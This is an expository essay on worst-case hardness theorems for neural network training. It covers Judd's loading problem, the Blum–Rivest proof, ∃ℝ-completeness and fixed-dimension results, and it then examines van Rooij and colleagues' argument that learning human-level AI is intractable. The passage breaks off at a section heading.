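# Is training neural networks hard? What worst-case hardness theorems do and do not imply for gradient descent in practice

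## Training as a computational problem, and what it means to call it hard

Training a neural network means choosing the numbers inside it, called weights, so that its outputs match a set of examples as closely as possible. Nearly everyone does this with some form of gradient descent, which starts from random weights and changes them step by step in the direction that lowers the error. Engineers train networks with billions of weights this way. Yet since 1988 theorists have been proving that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm finds the best weights for every architecture and every dataset, even when the networks are very small. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) points out this contrast between hardness in theory and efficient training in practice.

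The hardness theorems are consistent with the success of gradient descent in practice, because they concern a precisely defined problem and a precise sense of "hard", and an ordinary training run may not fit one or the other. Researchers disagree about where the mismatch lies.

### The training problem

A neural network consists of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The architecture specifies the number of neurons, their connections and their activation functions. For a given architecture, each setting $\theta$ of the weights and biases defines a function $f_\theta$ from inputs to outputs.

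Take $m$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$. The training problem is to find

$$\min_\theta L(\theta), \qquad L(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how far an output lies from its label; the squared loss, for instance, is $(f_\theta(x_i)-y_i)^2$. The statistical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), "empirical" because the average runs over the data in hand. Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*, point out that the goal here is a global minimum, the lowest loss any weights can reach, and that a point merely lower than its neighbours does not count.

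Complexity theory works mostly with yes/no questions, so theorists add a threshold $\gamma$ and ask whether any weights bring the total error to $\gamma$ or below. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) and *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of hard problems about real numbers, both define the problem this way. The yes/no question is no harder than finding the best weights, because anyone who has those weights can compute their total error and compare it with $\gamma$. So if the yes/no question is hard, finding the best weights is hard too.

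### Gradient descent, worked by hand

The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight grows. Gradient descent moves every weight the other way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t),$$

with a small step size $\eta$. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step, which is far cheaper on a large dataset.

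A network with one input, one hidden ReLU neuron and one output computes $f(x) = v\cdot\max(0, wx)$. Suppose we train it on two examples, input 1 with label 2 and input 2 with label 4, starting from $w = v = 1$. The hidden neuron and the output both equal 1 on the first example and 2 on the second, so the errors are $-1$ and $-2$, and the loss is $(1+4)/2 = 2.5$.

Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the output backwards, reusing the numbers from the forward pass. With two examples and squared loss, the slope of the loss with respect to each output equals the error, $-1$ and $-2$. The slope for $v$ is the sum of each error times its hidden value, $(-1)(1) + (-2)(2) = -5$. The slope for $w$ is the sum of each error times $v$ and the input, which is also $-5$ here. A step with $\eta = 0.05$ moves both weights to 1.25, and the loss falls to about 0.48. A second step brings it to about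 0.015. The weights are approaching a positive pair with $vw = 2$, and any such pair gives a loss of zero.

Gradient descent needs activation functions with useful slopes. A threshold neuron, which outputs 0 or 1, has slope zero almost everywhere, so its slope doesn't show which way to change the weights. The oldest hardness results are about networks of threshold neurons, including Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest's theorem on a network with three neurons.

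### What "hard" means

Theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length $n$, such as $n^2$. P is the class of yes/no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. For training, the input is the description of the network together with the whole dataset. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) concedes that an algorithm taking $1.00000001^n$ steps would beat one taking $n^{10000}$ in practice, but answers that polynomial time has matched practical speed often enough for theorists to accept the convention.

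NP is the class of problems whose solutions an efficient algorithm can check, whether or not an efficient algorithm can find them. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group of 300.

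A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbouring regions share a colour is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it would give us efficient algorithms for the friendship problem and tens of thousands of others.

#P (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of counting problems: how many solutions does an NP problem have? Counting is at least as hard as deciding whether a solution exists, and theorists believe it to be much harder.

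The existential theory of the reals, written ∃ℝ, covers problems equivalent to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Bertschinger and colleagues give a small instance, which asks whether there are $X$ and $Y$ with $X^2+Y^2\le 1$ and $Y^2 \ge 2X^2-1$. Setting both to zero works. The class contains NP and is probably larger, because a solution may need irrational numbers, which cannot be written out in finitely many digits for a checker. In *Why ReLU?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) object that real computers never store such numbers, and analyse training in the bit model, which counts operations on binary digits and allows only weights of reasonable length.

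Theorists compare the difficulty of problems using reductions, which are efficient translations of one problem into another. To show that training is NP-hard, a theorist can describe a quick procedure that turns any map into a network and a dataset, so that some weights fit the data if and only if the map can be coloured with three colours. An efficient training algorithm could then be used to colour maps efficiently. But the datasets produced this way are unusual, and the reduction gives no information about how hard it is to train on datasets unlike them.

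The conclusion that an NP-hard problem has no efficient algorithm also depends on P ≠ NP, which nearly all complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. In a post of 3 December 2026, Fortnow still listed the question as open, and he does not expect a proof "by man or machine" in his lifetime.

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but the hardness theorems for training remain as conditional as they were. VP ≠ VNP concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is found by multiplying together one entry from each row and column, then adding up the products over all ways of choosing them. The determinant is the same sum with some signs flipped, and it is easy to compute, but the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof shows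 no polynomial number of additions and multiplications suffices to compute the permanent. An ordinary computer can also manipulate individual bits, which the theorem does not cover, so it does not settle P versus NP.

### Four questions that go by the name of training

Much of the confusion about these theorems comes from running together four tasks.

One task is to find the best weights for given data, which is the training problem defined above. In the two-weight example, that means finding a pair with $vw = 2$.

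Another task is to find a function that predicts new data. A network that has memorised its examples may predict badly, and a good predictor need not have the best possible weights, or even the prescribed architecture. With enough examples, weights that fit the sample as well as possible also predict nearly as well as the architecture allows, and Livni and colleagues note that the number of examples needed grows roughly in line with the number of connections. A fast method for fitting would therefore also be a fast method for learning to predict, so if prediction is hard, fitting is hard too. But hardness of fitting does not imply hardness of prediction. Bertschinger and colleagues, whose own theorem is about fitting, know of no direct implication from it for the difficulty of learning to predict.

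Computing one gradient, the pair $(-5, -5)$ in the example, is a much smaller task than training. For ReLU networks it takes polynomial time even with exact arithmetic. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that computing a chosen binary digit of the exact gradient is #P-hard for deep networks with a polynomial activation, such as squaring.

The last task is finding a point where the gradient is zero, so that gradient descent stops. The loss at such a point may be high. If the example network starts from $w = -1$ and $v = 1$, the hidden neuron outputs 0 on both examples, both slopes are zero, and gradient descent stays at a loss of 10, although a loss of zero is possible. Finding a stopping point is less demanding than finding the best weights, but it can still be difficult in general. Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020) prove in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* that the search problems gradient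 descent can solve on a bounded region are exactly those in both PPAD and PLS, two classes of search problems in which a solution always exists and the difficulty lies in finding it.

### The conditions attached to a theorem

Even with the task fixed, hardness theorems differ in what they assume about the data and what they demand of the algorithm.

*Worst-case hardness* means that no efficient algorithm succeeds on every instance, so one contrived family of datasets is enough to prove it. *Average-case hardness* is a much stronger claim: no efficient algorithm succeeds on typical instances drawn from a stated distribution. A problem can be hard in the worst case without being hard on average. For example, theorems show that networks with one hidden layer are intractable to learn in the worst case, but *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Near Optimal?* (2022) reports that SGD learned such networks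 well when their weights came from a natural random distribution.

A *promise gap* is a guarantee that the best value is either at most $a$ or at least some larger $b$, so the algorithm only has to tell the two cases apart. For example, either some assignment satisfies all the clauses of a logical formula, or every assignment violates at least a tenth of them. Without a gap, a problem might be hard only because the algorithm must distinguish a loss of zero from a loss of one billionth. If the problem is hard even with a gap, then approximating the best value is also hard, and a wider gap means that even coarser approximations are hard.

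In the *realizable* case, some setting of the weights fits the data perfectly, as in the worked example. In the *agnostic* case, there may be no such setting, and the algorithm is judged against the best available fit. If the second label in the worked example were 5 instead of 4, no weights would fit both data points, and the lowest possible loss would be 0.1. Whether a problem is hard can depend on which case applies. Goel and colleagues note that fitting a single ReLU is easy in the realizable case, where it becomes a linear program (a standard type of problem with fast algorithms), and prove that it is NP-hard in the agnostic case.

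A *proper* learner must output a function of the prescribed form, while an *improper* learner may output anything that predicts well and runs fast. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, illustrates the difference with rules made of three alternatives, each a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "(dry and warm) or (dry and weekend) or (holiday)". Finding such a rule from examples is intractable unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem efficiently. But any such rule is equivalent to a long list of clauses that must all hold, each joining three conditions with "or". An improper learner can start with every possible clause and remove those that a positive example violates. This takes polynomial time but needs more examples. Some classes of network are hard even for improper learners, but the proofs need further assumptions, such as the security of an encryption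 scheme.

The remaining condition restricts how the learner gets its information. A *statistical query (SQ) algorithm* specifies a bounded quantity to compute from each example and a tolerance $\tau$. It receives the average of that quantity over the data distribution, correct to within $\tau$, rather than individual examples. It might request the fraction of examples in which the first input bit and the label are both 1, to within 0.01. Answering one such query takes on the order of $1/\tau^2$ samples, or about ten thousand in this case.

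The gradient over a whole distribution is an average, so theorists model full-batch gradient descent as an SQ algorithm, and lower bounds for SQ algorithms apply to it. The best-known bound concerns parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of the input bits is odd. The model fits SGD less well, because a small batch can leak information about individual examples. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) shows that the amount of leakage depends on the batch size and the numerical precision of the gradients.

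### Five views

Some read the theorems as a limit on what AI can learn from data, and the strongest version of this view holds that they rule out reaching human-level AI by learning. Others, including Livni and colleagues, think engineers solve an easier problem than the one the theorems describe, because they can train networks much larger than the task requires. Doron-Arad and Mossel suggest that the difficulty of computing gradients helps explain why engineers favour ReLU-like activation functions over polynomials. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, start from the premise that practical targets must have some structure that the hard cases lack. On the remaining view, a model assigns probabilities to whatever it cannot learn, as one would to a coin toss, and can still be very useful.

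## What has been proved about finding the best weights

Proponents of all five views accept the same theorems about the training problem. The proofs are all reductions from problems already proved hard. The theorems differ mostly in what counts as part of the input. Some include the architecture, and these show that no efficient algorithm works for every architecture. An engineer who trains only one sensible design need not worry much about them, but has more reason to worry about theorems that fix the architecture and vary only the data.

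### Judd's loading problem

Judd (1988), in *Neural Network Design and the Complexity of Learning*, proved that it is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP) to decide whether a given network can store a given list of input–output pairs. Judd called this the loading problem. Its input includes the network's full wiring diagram as well as the pairs, so someone constructing hard cases can choose both to make the problem as difficult as possible.

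Much of the difficulty comes from how the network is wired. Honavar (1992), in *Book Review, Neural Network Design and the Complexity of Learning*, reports that the problem stays NP-complete even if the network has depth 2 and at most three connections into each neuron. It also stays NP-complete if each item is at most two bits long, if the network has to get only 67% of the items right, or if there are no more than three items to store, so the difficulty can hardly come from the amount of data.

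Judd also looked for wiring that makes loading easy. For shallow networks, Judd used a graph showing how the parts of the network that feed different outputs overlap. Loading takes polynomial time if this graph is close to a tree, but is still NP-complete if it is a two-dimensional grid. Judd also argued that generalising must be intractable, since a network that cannot memorise its examples cannot generalise from them. This holds only for a proper learner, which must use the prescribed network.

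### Three neurons are enough

Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, pointed out that Judd's proof does not identify any single hard network. Judd's networks also have irregular connections, and their number of hidden neurons grows with the number of inputs. This left open whether small, regular networks are easy to train. Blum and Rivest proved that training is NP-complete even for a network with $n$ binary inputs, two hidden threshold neurons, A and B, that each receive every input, and one threshold neuron that combines A and B into the output. The training problem is to decide, given only the examples, whether any weights and thresholds classify all of them correctly, and $n$ grows with the examples.

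The proof starts from Set Splitting, which is NP-complete. Given some elements and a list of subsets, the task is to decide whether the elements can be divided into two parts so that no listed subset lies wholly inside one part. A host faces this problem when seating guests at two tables and wanting certain groups of friends split between them.

Each data point has one coordinate per element. The origin gets label 1. Each element's unit vector, which has a 1 in that element's coordinate and 0 everywhere else, gets label 0. For each listed subset, the sum of its members' unit vectors is a data point with label 1.

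For example, if the elements are 1, 2 and 3 and the listed subsets are {1,2} and {1,3}, splitting the elements into {1} and {2,3} solves the puzzle, because each listed subset has a member on both sides. The split determines the weights. A has weight $-1$ on the members of {1} and $3$ on the others, which gives $(-1,3,3)$. B has weight $-1$ on the members of {2,3} and $3$ on the other element, which gives $(3,-1,-1)$. Each of these neurons outputs 1 when its weighted sum exceeds $-1/2$, and the output neuron outputs 1 when A and B both do.

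| Input | Stands for | Label | Sum at A | Sum at B | A, B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | origin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 100 | element 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 010 | element 2 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 001 | element 3 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 110 | {1,2} | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 101 | {1,3} | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1, 1 | 1 |

Every output matches its label. The same construction works for any solvable puzzle with $n$ elements if the large weight is $n$. A listed subset that is not inside A's part has at least one member with weight $n$ and at most $n-1$ members with weight $-1$, so its sum at A is at least 1.

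Conversely, any weights that fit the data yield a solution to the puzzle, which is what makes training hard. Suppose some weights fit every point and the output neuron computes "A and B". The origin has label 1, so A outputs 1 there. The weighted sum at the origin is 0, so A's threshold $\theta$ must be negative. Part one consists of the elements whose unit vectors make A output 0, and part two consists of the rest. The unit vectors for part two have label 0, but A outputs 1 on them, so B must output 0.

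No listed subset lies wholly inside part one. If a subset with $k$ members did, each member would have a weight of at most $\theta$ at A, so the subset's point would have a sum of at most $k\theta$. Since $\theta$ is negative, $k\theta \le \theta$, and A would output 0, which contradicts the point's label of 1. The same argument with B's threshold covers part two, so the weights give a solution to the puzzle.

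If we add {2,3} to the list in the example, the puzzle has no solution, because two of the three elements must share a part and every pair is now on the list. By the argument just given, no weights fit the seven points when the output neuron computes "and".

The proof so far fails if the output neuron computes "or" instead. Let A output 1 when no input is on, and let B output 1 when at least two are. Then "A or B" gives the correct label for the origin, every unit vector and every listed subset with two or more members, whether or not the puzzle has a solution. Blum and Rivest rule out "or" by adding three inputs, which are 0 on all the earlier points, and six points, which are 0 on all the earlier inputs. On the three new inputs, 101 and 011 get label 1, while 100, 010, 001 and 111 get label 0.

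An "or" cannot fit these points. Counting the origin, three points now have label 1 (000, 101 and 011). Each must switch on A or B, so one of these neurons switches on for at least two of them, and it must stay off for all points with label 0. But the midpoint between 000 and 101 is also the midpoint between 100 and 001, which have label 0. A neuron whose sum exceeds its threshold at 000 and 101 also exceeds it at the midpoint, and so at 100 or 001. The other two pairs fail in the same way, and so does a single hidden neuron. An "and" still works if A gets the extra weights $(1,1,-1)$ and B gets $(-1,-1,1)$. Both sums are then 0 on the two new points with label 1, and one of the sums is $-1$ on each new point with label 0.

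The example becomes a dataset of 12 points on 6 inputs. In general, a puzzle with $n$ elements and $m$ subsets becomes a dataset of $n+m+7$ points on $n+3$ inputs, which a computer can write down quickly. An efficient algorithm for training the three-neuron network would therefore solve Set Splitting efficiently, and so every other problem in NP.

The theorem also holds when every weight must be $+1$ or $-1$. It extends to regular networks with more hidden neurons, up to any polynomial in $n$, as long as the output neuron must compute "and".

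### From threshold neurons to ReLU

Training can be hard even without threshold neurons, which give gradient descent no slope to follow. In *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions*, DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag (1995) proved the same kind of result for three neurons with a continuous, piecewise-linear activation. They also observed that training such a fixed network takes polynomial time if the number of inputs stays constant. For ReLU networks with one output, Goel and colleagues showed that finding a perfect fit is easy with one ReLU but NP-hard with two hidden ones. They also proved that some kinds of approximate training are hard.

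### Harder than NP

NP-hardness gives only a lower bound on the difficulty of training, and two later papers determined its exact complexity. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, proved that the general training problem is ∃ℝ-complete, meaning that it is in the class ∃ℝ and is at least as hard as every other problem in that class. The problem remains this hard even when the network has one hidden layer and three outputs, the data are all zeros and ones, and the target error is zero. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* credits Zhang with an earlier result, from 1992, for networks in which some of the weights are given in advance.

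Abrahamsen and colleagues encode real numbers as weights, whereas Blum and Rivest encode a yes/no choice for each element. They start from systems of equations of the forms $x+y=z$ and $x\cdot y=1$, which can express any problem in ∃ℝ, and represent the unknowns as weights. Every neuron passes on its weighted sum unchanged, so a signal that travels through two connections is multiplied by both weights. An example with input 1 and label 1 on such a path forces the two weights to satisfy $xy=1$, much as the data in the two-weight network forced $vw=2$. An example that sends two signals to the same output, with label 0, forces a sum of weights to be zero. Weights that fit all the examples therefore solve the equations.

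The proof depends on the architecture being part of the input. Abrahamsen and colleagues choose the connections so that signals combine only where an equation needs them to. Bertschinger and colleagues note that these same cases would be easy if every neuron in one layer were connected to every neuron in the next, because training would reduce to a standard matrix factorisation. Engineers generally choose connections that make training easier, so the 2021 theorem left considerable doubt about whether ordinary networks are as hard to train.

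Bertschinger and colleagues proved that finding the best weights is still ∃ℝ-complete even without unusual wiring, in fully connected networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and two outputs. An instance of the problem consists of the data, the number of hidden neurons and the target error. The problem remains this hard even when the data have only 13 different labels and the number of data points is proportional to the number of hidden neurons.

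The proof works with the shape of the function the network computes instead of its weights, because many different settings of the weights give the same function. With two inputs, the function's graph is a surface. Each hidden ReLU neuron adds one straight crease to it, and between creases the surface is flat, though possibly tilted. Bertschinger and colleagues place rows of data points so that any network with the allowed number of creases must form a strip of known shape with only one free slope, which represents an unknown real number. Where strips cross, their heights add up, so one data point at the crossing makes their slopes satisfy a linear equation.

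The proof needs the second output to express the nonlinear equation $xy=1$. Both outputs use the same hidden neurons, so their creases lie in the same places. Because only five creases are available for a strip, the two outputs have to share three of them, which makes their slopes depend on each other in the nonlinear way the proof requires. With one output the problem is NP-complete, which a search algorithm by Arora and colleagues helps to establish. Adding a second output neuron is enough to move the problem into the harder class.

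The proof also shows that some datasets with whole-number coordinates can be fitted perfectly only with irrational weights. Bertschinger and colleagues show that for any algebraic number, such as $\sqrt{2}$, some dataset cannot be fitted perfectly without it. Rounded weights may still come very close. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that if the weights must have a reasonably short description, ReLU training is only NP-complete.

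Engineers have excellent general solvers for NP-complete problems, yet they train networks by backpropagation. Abrahamsen and colleagues attribute this to ∃ℝ-completeness, which they argue makes training too hard for those solvers. I would not rely on this explanation, because it concerns exact optima in exact arithmetic, and gradient descent does not reliably find those either.

Abrahamsen and colleagues list the contrived architecture, the requirement of an exact optimum and the use of exact arithmetic as limitations of their theorem, and they treat it only as an indication of practical difficulty.

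Exact training may be even harder for smooth activations such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve built from the exponential function. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, there may be no algorithm that can decide the exact training problem for some such activations.

### Two inputs, one output

Low-dimensional data are often easier to handle, and for a while it seemed that this might make exact training tractable. An algorithm by Arora and colleagues finds the best weights for a network with $d$ inputs, $k$ hidden ReLU neurons and one output in time that grows roughly as $2^k n^{dk}$, where $n$ is the number of data points. This is polynomial in $n$ when $d$ and $k$ are fixed, but the exponent grows with $k$. With two inputs, the time grows roughly as $n^6$ for three hidden neurons and $n^{200}$ for a hundred. Arora and colleagues asked whether another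 algorithm could run in time polynomial in both $n$ and $k$ when $d$ is constant.

*Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) proved that deciding whether a perfect fit exists is NP-hard even for networks with two inputs and one output. Fixing the input dimension therefore does not make a polynomial-time algorithm possible unless P = NP. Each problem instance consists of labelled points in the plane, the number of hidden neurons and the target error. The proof needs the number of hidden neurons to grow with the size of the instance, whereas Blum and Rivest's network grows only in its number of inputs. The theorem is therefore consistent with the polynomial-time result of DasGupta and colleagues, which applies to networks of fixed size.

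The building block is a ridge that Froese and Hertrich call a levee. Write $t = x_2 - s x_1$, where $s$ is the slope of the levee's course across the plane, and $[z]_+$ for $\max(0,z)$. Four hidden neurons produce

$$[t+2]_+ - [t+1]_+ - [t-1]_+ + [t-2]_+,$$

which is 0 far from the line $t=0$, climbs to 1, stays level for a while and comes down again. At $t=0$ the four terms are 2, 1, 0 and 0, which gives a height of 1. At $t=3$ they are 5, 4, 2 and 1, and the height is back to 0.

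Three columns of data points force any four neurons that fit them to form a levee through a given spot, but the levee could still run in many directions. To restrict it to a few permitted directions, Froese and Hertrich put a point with label 0 in each gap between neighbouring permitted levees. A levee running in an intermediate direction would pass over one of these points and make the network's output there greater than 0, so the levee must run in one of the permitted directions to fit the data. The proof combines many such choices to encode a logic puzzle in which exactly one variable in each given group of three must be true.

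Padding the inputs with zeros extends the theorem to any larger number of inputs. Froese and Hertrich also show that, for networks with just four hidden neurons, the exponent of $n$ must grow at least in proportion to the number of inputs $d$. This assumes that no algorithm solves 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula whose clauses have three alternatives each, in less than exponential time. The exponent in Arora and colleagues' algorithm is therefore close to the best possible. Many cases become easy when the numbers of inputs and neurons are both constant, but Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2023), in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, call the complexity of training constant-size ReLU networks in general a prominent open question.

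### Finding the smallest network

If the architecture is not fixed, one can also ask how small the network can be. Lee (2026) proved, in *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, that it is NP-hard to compute the smallest number of hidden neurons with which a network with two hidden layers can match a given ReLU network to within a given tolerance. The problem involves no dataset, and it is NP-hard for every fixed number of inputs and outputs, even one of each.

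The proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a target network that reads the binary digits of its first input as truth values for the variables. Around each number whose digits satisfy the formula, the target has a narrow plateau of height 1. Lee adds a small bump elsewhere so that the target is never zero everywhere. If no assignment satisfies the formula, only the bump remains, and a network with no hidden neurons that always outputs 0 is within the tolerance. If some assignment does, the target also has a plateau, and any acceptable network with $d$ inputs needs at least $d+2$ hidden neurons. Computing the smallest acceptable size therefore reveals whether the formula has a solution.

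This theorem is relevant to people who compress networks or search for architectures, but its hard cases require extreme accuracy. For a formula with 30 variables and a target with one input, the guaranteed width of a plateau is $2^{-33}$, about one part in nine billion, and the tolerance is half of that. If an error of one in a million is acceptable, the hard cases come only from formulas with about 16 variables or fewer, and a computer can try all 65,536 assignments of a 16-variable formula almost instantly.

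### What the reductions leave open

If P ≠ NP, these reductions rule out an efficient algorithm that succeeds on every dataset. The datasets in these proofs are constructed to encode other hard problems, so the proofs do not show how often ordinary data, such as photographs or speech recordings, is equally hard.

Honavar raised this objection in 1992. Judd measured difficulty by the size of the network and the number of items. Honavar doubted that this was the right measure, because it leaves out regularities in the data and the fit between the data and the network. Honavar was especially interested in data where similar items have similar labels. Blum and Rivest's points lack this property, because the origin has label 1 and changing any one of the original inputs gives a point with label 0.

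Still, smoothness alone does not make exact training easy. Whenever one of Bertschinger and colleagues' datasets has a perfect fit, it has one whose output changes only slowly with the input. The difficulty comes from having to fit the data with so few hidden neurons. This limit matters in all the ReLU results about fitting data, since a network with at least as many hidden neurons as data points can fit any labels, provided identical inputs have identical labels.

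Blum and Rivest left open whether a different network, or a different encoding of the inputs, might make a hard dataset easy. Adding the products of pairs of inputs makes their own datasets easy. Let $s$ be the number of inputs that are on, and let $p$ be the product of the first two extra inputs. The rule "output 1 if $(s-1)^2 - 10p > 1/2$" labels every point correctly, provided each listed subset has at least two members. Because the inputs are binary, a single threshold neuron can compute this rule from the inputs and their pairwise products, and linear programming can train such a neuron in polynomial time. The neuron can fit the data whether or not the puzzle has a solution, so training it does not help solve the puzzle. The hardness result depends on using a three-neuron network to fit these data.

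The reductions above involve no distribution over datasets, so they give no evidence about whether ordinary datasets are hard or easy. Only an average-case hardness theorem could show that ordinary datasets are hard.

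## The view that these theorems limit what AI can learn from data

Some cognitive scientists believe a hardness theorem shows that no method can learn human-level intelligence from examples of human behaviour in a realistic amount of time. The most developed case for this view is *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). Its theorem covers every learning method, including gradient descent on networks of any design.

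They accept for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation. If so, a program that behaves like a person exists, because people's brains run one, and they allow that it may run fast. But they claim that finding such a program from examples is hard. Finding a program can be much harder than running it. For example, anyone with the key can apply a cipher quickly, but working out the key from the cipher's outputs may be infeasible.

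### AI-by-Learning

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs $(s, b)$, where $s$ is a situation and $b$ is something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

A situation is a string of $n$ bits, and a behaviour is a string of some other fixed length. $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the smaller set of behaviours that count as human-like in situation $s$. Someone who picks a behaviour at random therefore succeeds with probability $|B_s|/|B|$, which is the chance level. The AI-by-Learning problem is to find, given a number $K$ and a way of sampling from $\mathcal{D}$, a program of length at most $K$ for an algorithm $A$ with

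$$\Pr_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_n}\big[A(s)\in B_s\big] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n).$$

The learner may fail most of the time, as long as it finds such a program with probability at least $\delta(n)$. Both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ must be non-negligible, meaning that for large $n$ they stay above $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. An advantage can shrink like $1/n^3$ but not like $1/2^n$.

This is a very low bar. Suppose a behaviour is a reply of 50 characters, each a letter or a space. There are about $4\times 10^{71}$ such strings. Even if a trillion of them were sensible replies to a given remark, a random string would be one of them less than once in $10^{59}$ attempts. A chatbot that replied sensibly one time in a hundred would be far above chance.

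### Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which van Rooij and colleagues describe as somewhat unnatural and as having no special connection to human cognition. The input is a number $k$ and a way of sampling examples, each consisting of $n$ bits and a one-bit label. The solver also has a promise that one of these cases holds:

- *Perfect case*: some efficient program of length at most $k$ always gives the correct label.
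- *Chance case*: no program of length at most $k$, however slow, gives the correct label with probability above $1/2 + 1/2^{n^{1-c}}$, where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

With $n = 1000$ and $c = 0.1$, the excess over one half is about $1/2^{500}$, so the promise gap is nearly as wide as possible. In *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, Hirahara (2022) used a randomised reduction to prove that telling the cases apart is still NP-hard. So an efficient solver exists only if randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem efficiently.

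In Hirahara's hard cases, the label of each example is a random secret bit. Hirahara splits this bit into shares according to a rule about who may learn it, such as "Ann and Bob together, or Carol alone". Under this rule, Carol's share is the secret itself. Ann's share is a fresh random bit, and Bob's is 0 if Ann's bit equals the secret and 1 otherwise. Ann and Bob can recover the secret together, but neither can alone.

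Each person also has a key, a long random string that stays the same in every example. To encrypt a share, Hirahara draws a new random string of the same length as the key, counts the positions where both it and the key have a one, and flips the share if the count is odd. Each example's input consists of everyone's new strings and encrypted shares.

A program can predict the label if it contains enough keys to satisfy the rule. In this example Carol's key is enough. Random keys can't be compressed, so a program's length limits how many it can contain, and a program too short to hold enough keys can do no better than chance. So finding the shortest program that predicts well amounts to finding the smallest group of people that satisfies the rule. This is trivial with three people, but with many people and a complicated rule, even approximating the smallest group is NP-hard.

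### Turning a learner into a solver

Van Rooij and colleagues show how to use any efficient method $M$ for AI-by-Learning to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. They set $K = k$ and treat the $n$-bit inputs as situations and the two labels as behaviours, so the chance level is one half. They run $M$ several times, test each program it returns on fresh samples, and keep the most accurate one. If that program clearly beats chance, the answer is "perfect", and otherwise it is "chance".

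For example, suppose that $M$ succeeds in only 1% of its runs, and that a successful run gives a program with 52% accuracy. The probability that $M$ fails in all of 500 runs is below 1%. Testing each program on 40,000 fresh samples, with a cut-off of 51%, is enough to distinguish 52% accuracy from 50%. In the chance case, every program $M$ can return is right about half the time, and the probability that any of the 500 scores above 51% is below 2%. For larger $n$, the success rate and the advantage may shrink, but no faster than $1/n^d$, so the numbers of runs and samples needed stay polynomial in $n$.

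An efficient learner would therefore give an efficient solver for an NP-hard problem. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI-by-Learning is intractable and call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues infer from the theorem that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human-like but isn't. On this view, engineers who finish their work in months or years must have cut short a search that would take an astronomical time. Van Rooij and colleagues say that the resulting systems don't even reach the low bar in the definition, and are "off by light-years, wrong in exponentially many situations". They expect careful tests to expose every such system.

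They also rule out building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could efficiently build each capacity, such as language or perception, and efficiently combine them, they would have an efficient way to build the whole mind, which contradicts the theorem. They also use the theorem against the claim that human-level AI is inevitable, since anyone who claims that a search is bound to succeed needs a search method that finishes in a realistic time.

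A system can make exponentially many errors and still have a low error rate. There are about $10^{30}$ situations of 100 bits, so a system that erred in one situation out of a million would be wrong in about $10^{24}$ of them. As the number of bits $n$ grew, the number of errors would grow exponentially while the error rate stayed at one in a million. Showing that a system is far from human-like therefore requires a bound on its error rate. The Ingenia Theorem provides one, but only for the distributions to which it applies.

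### Two meanings of one letter

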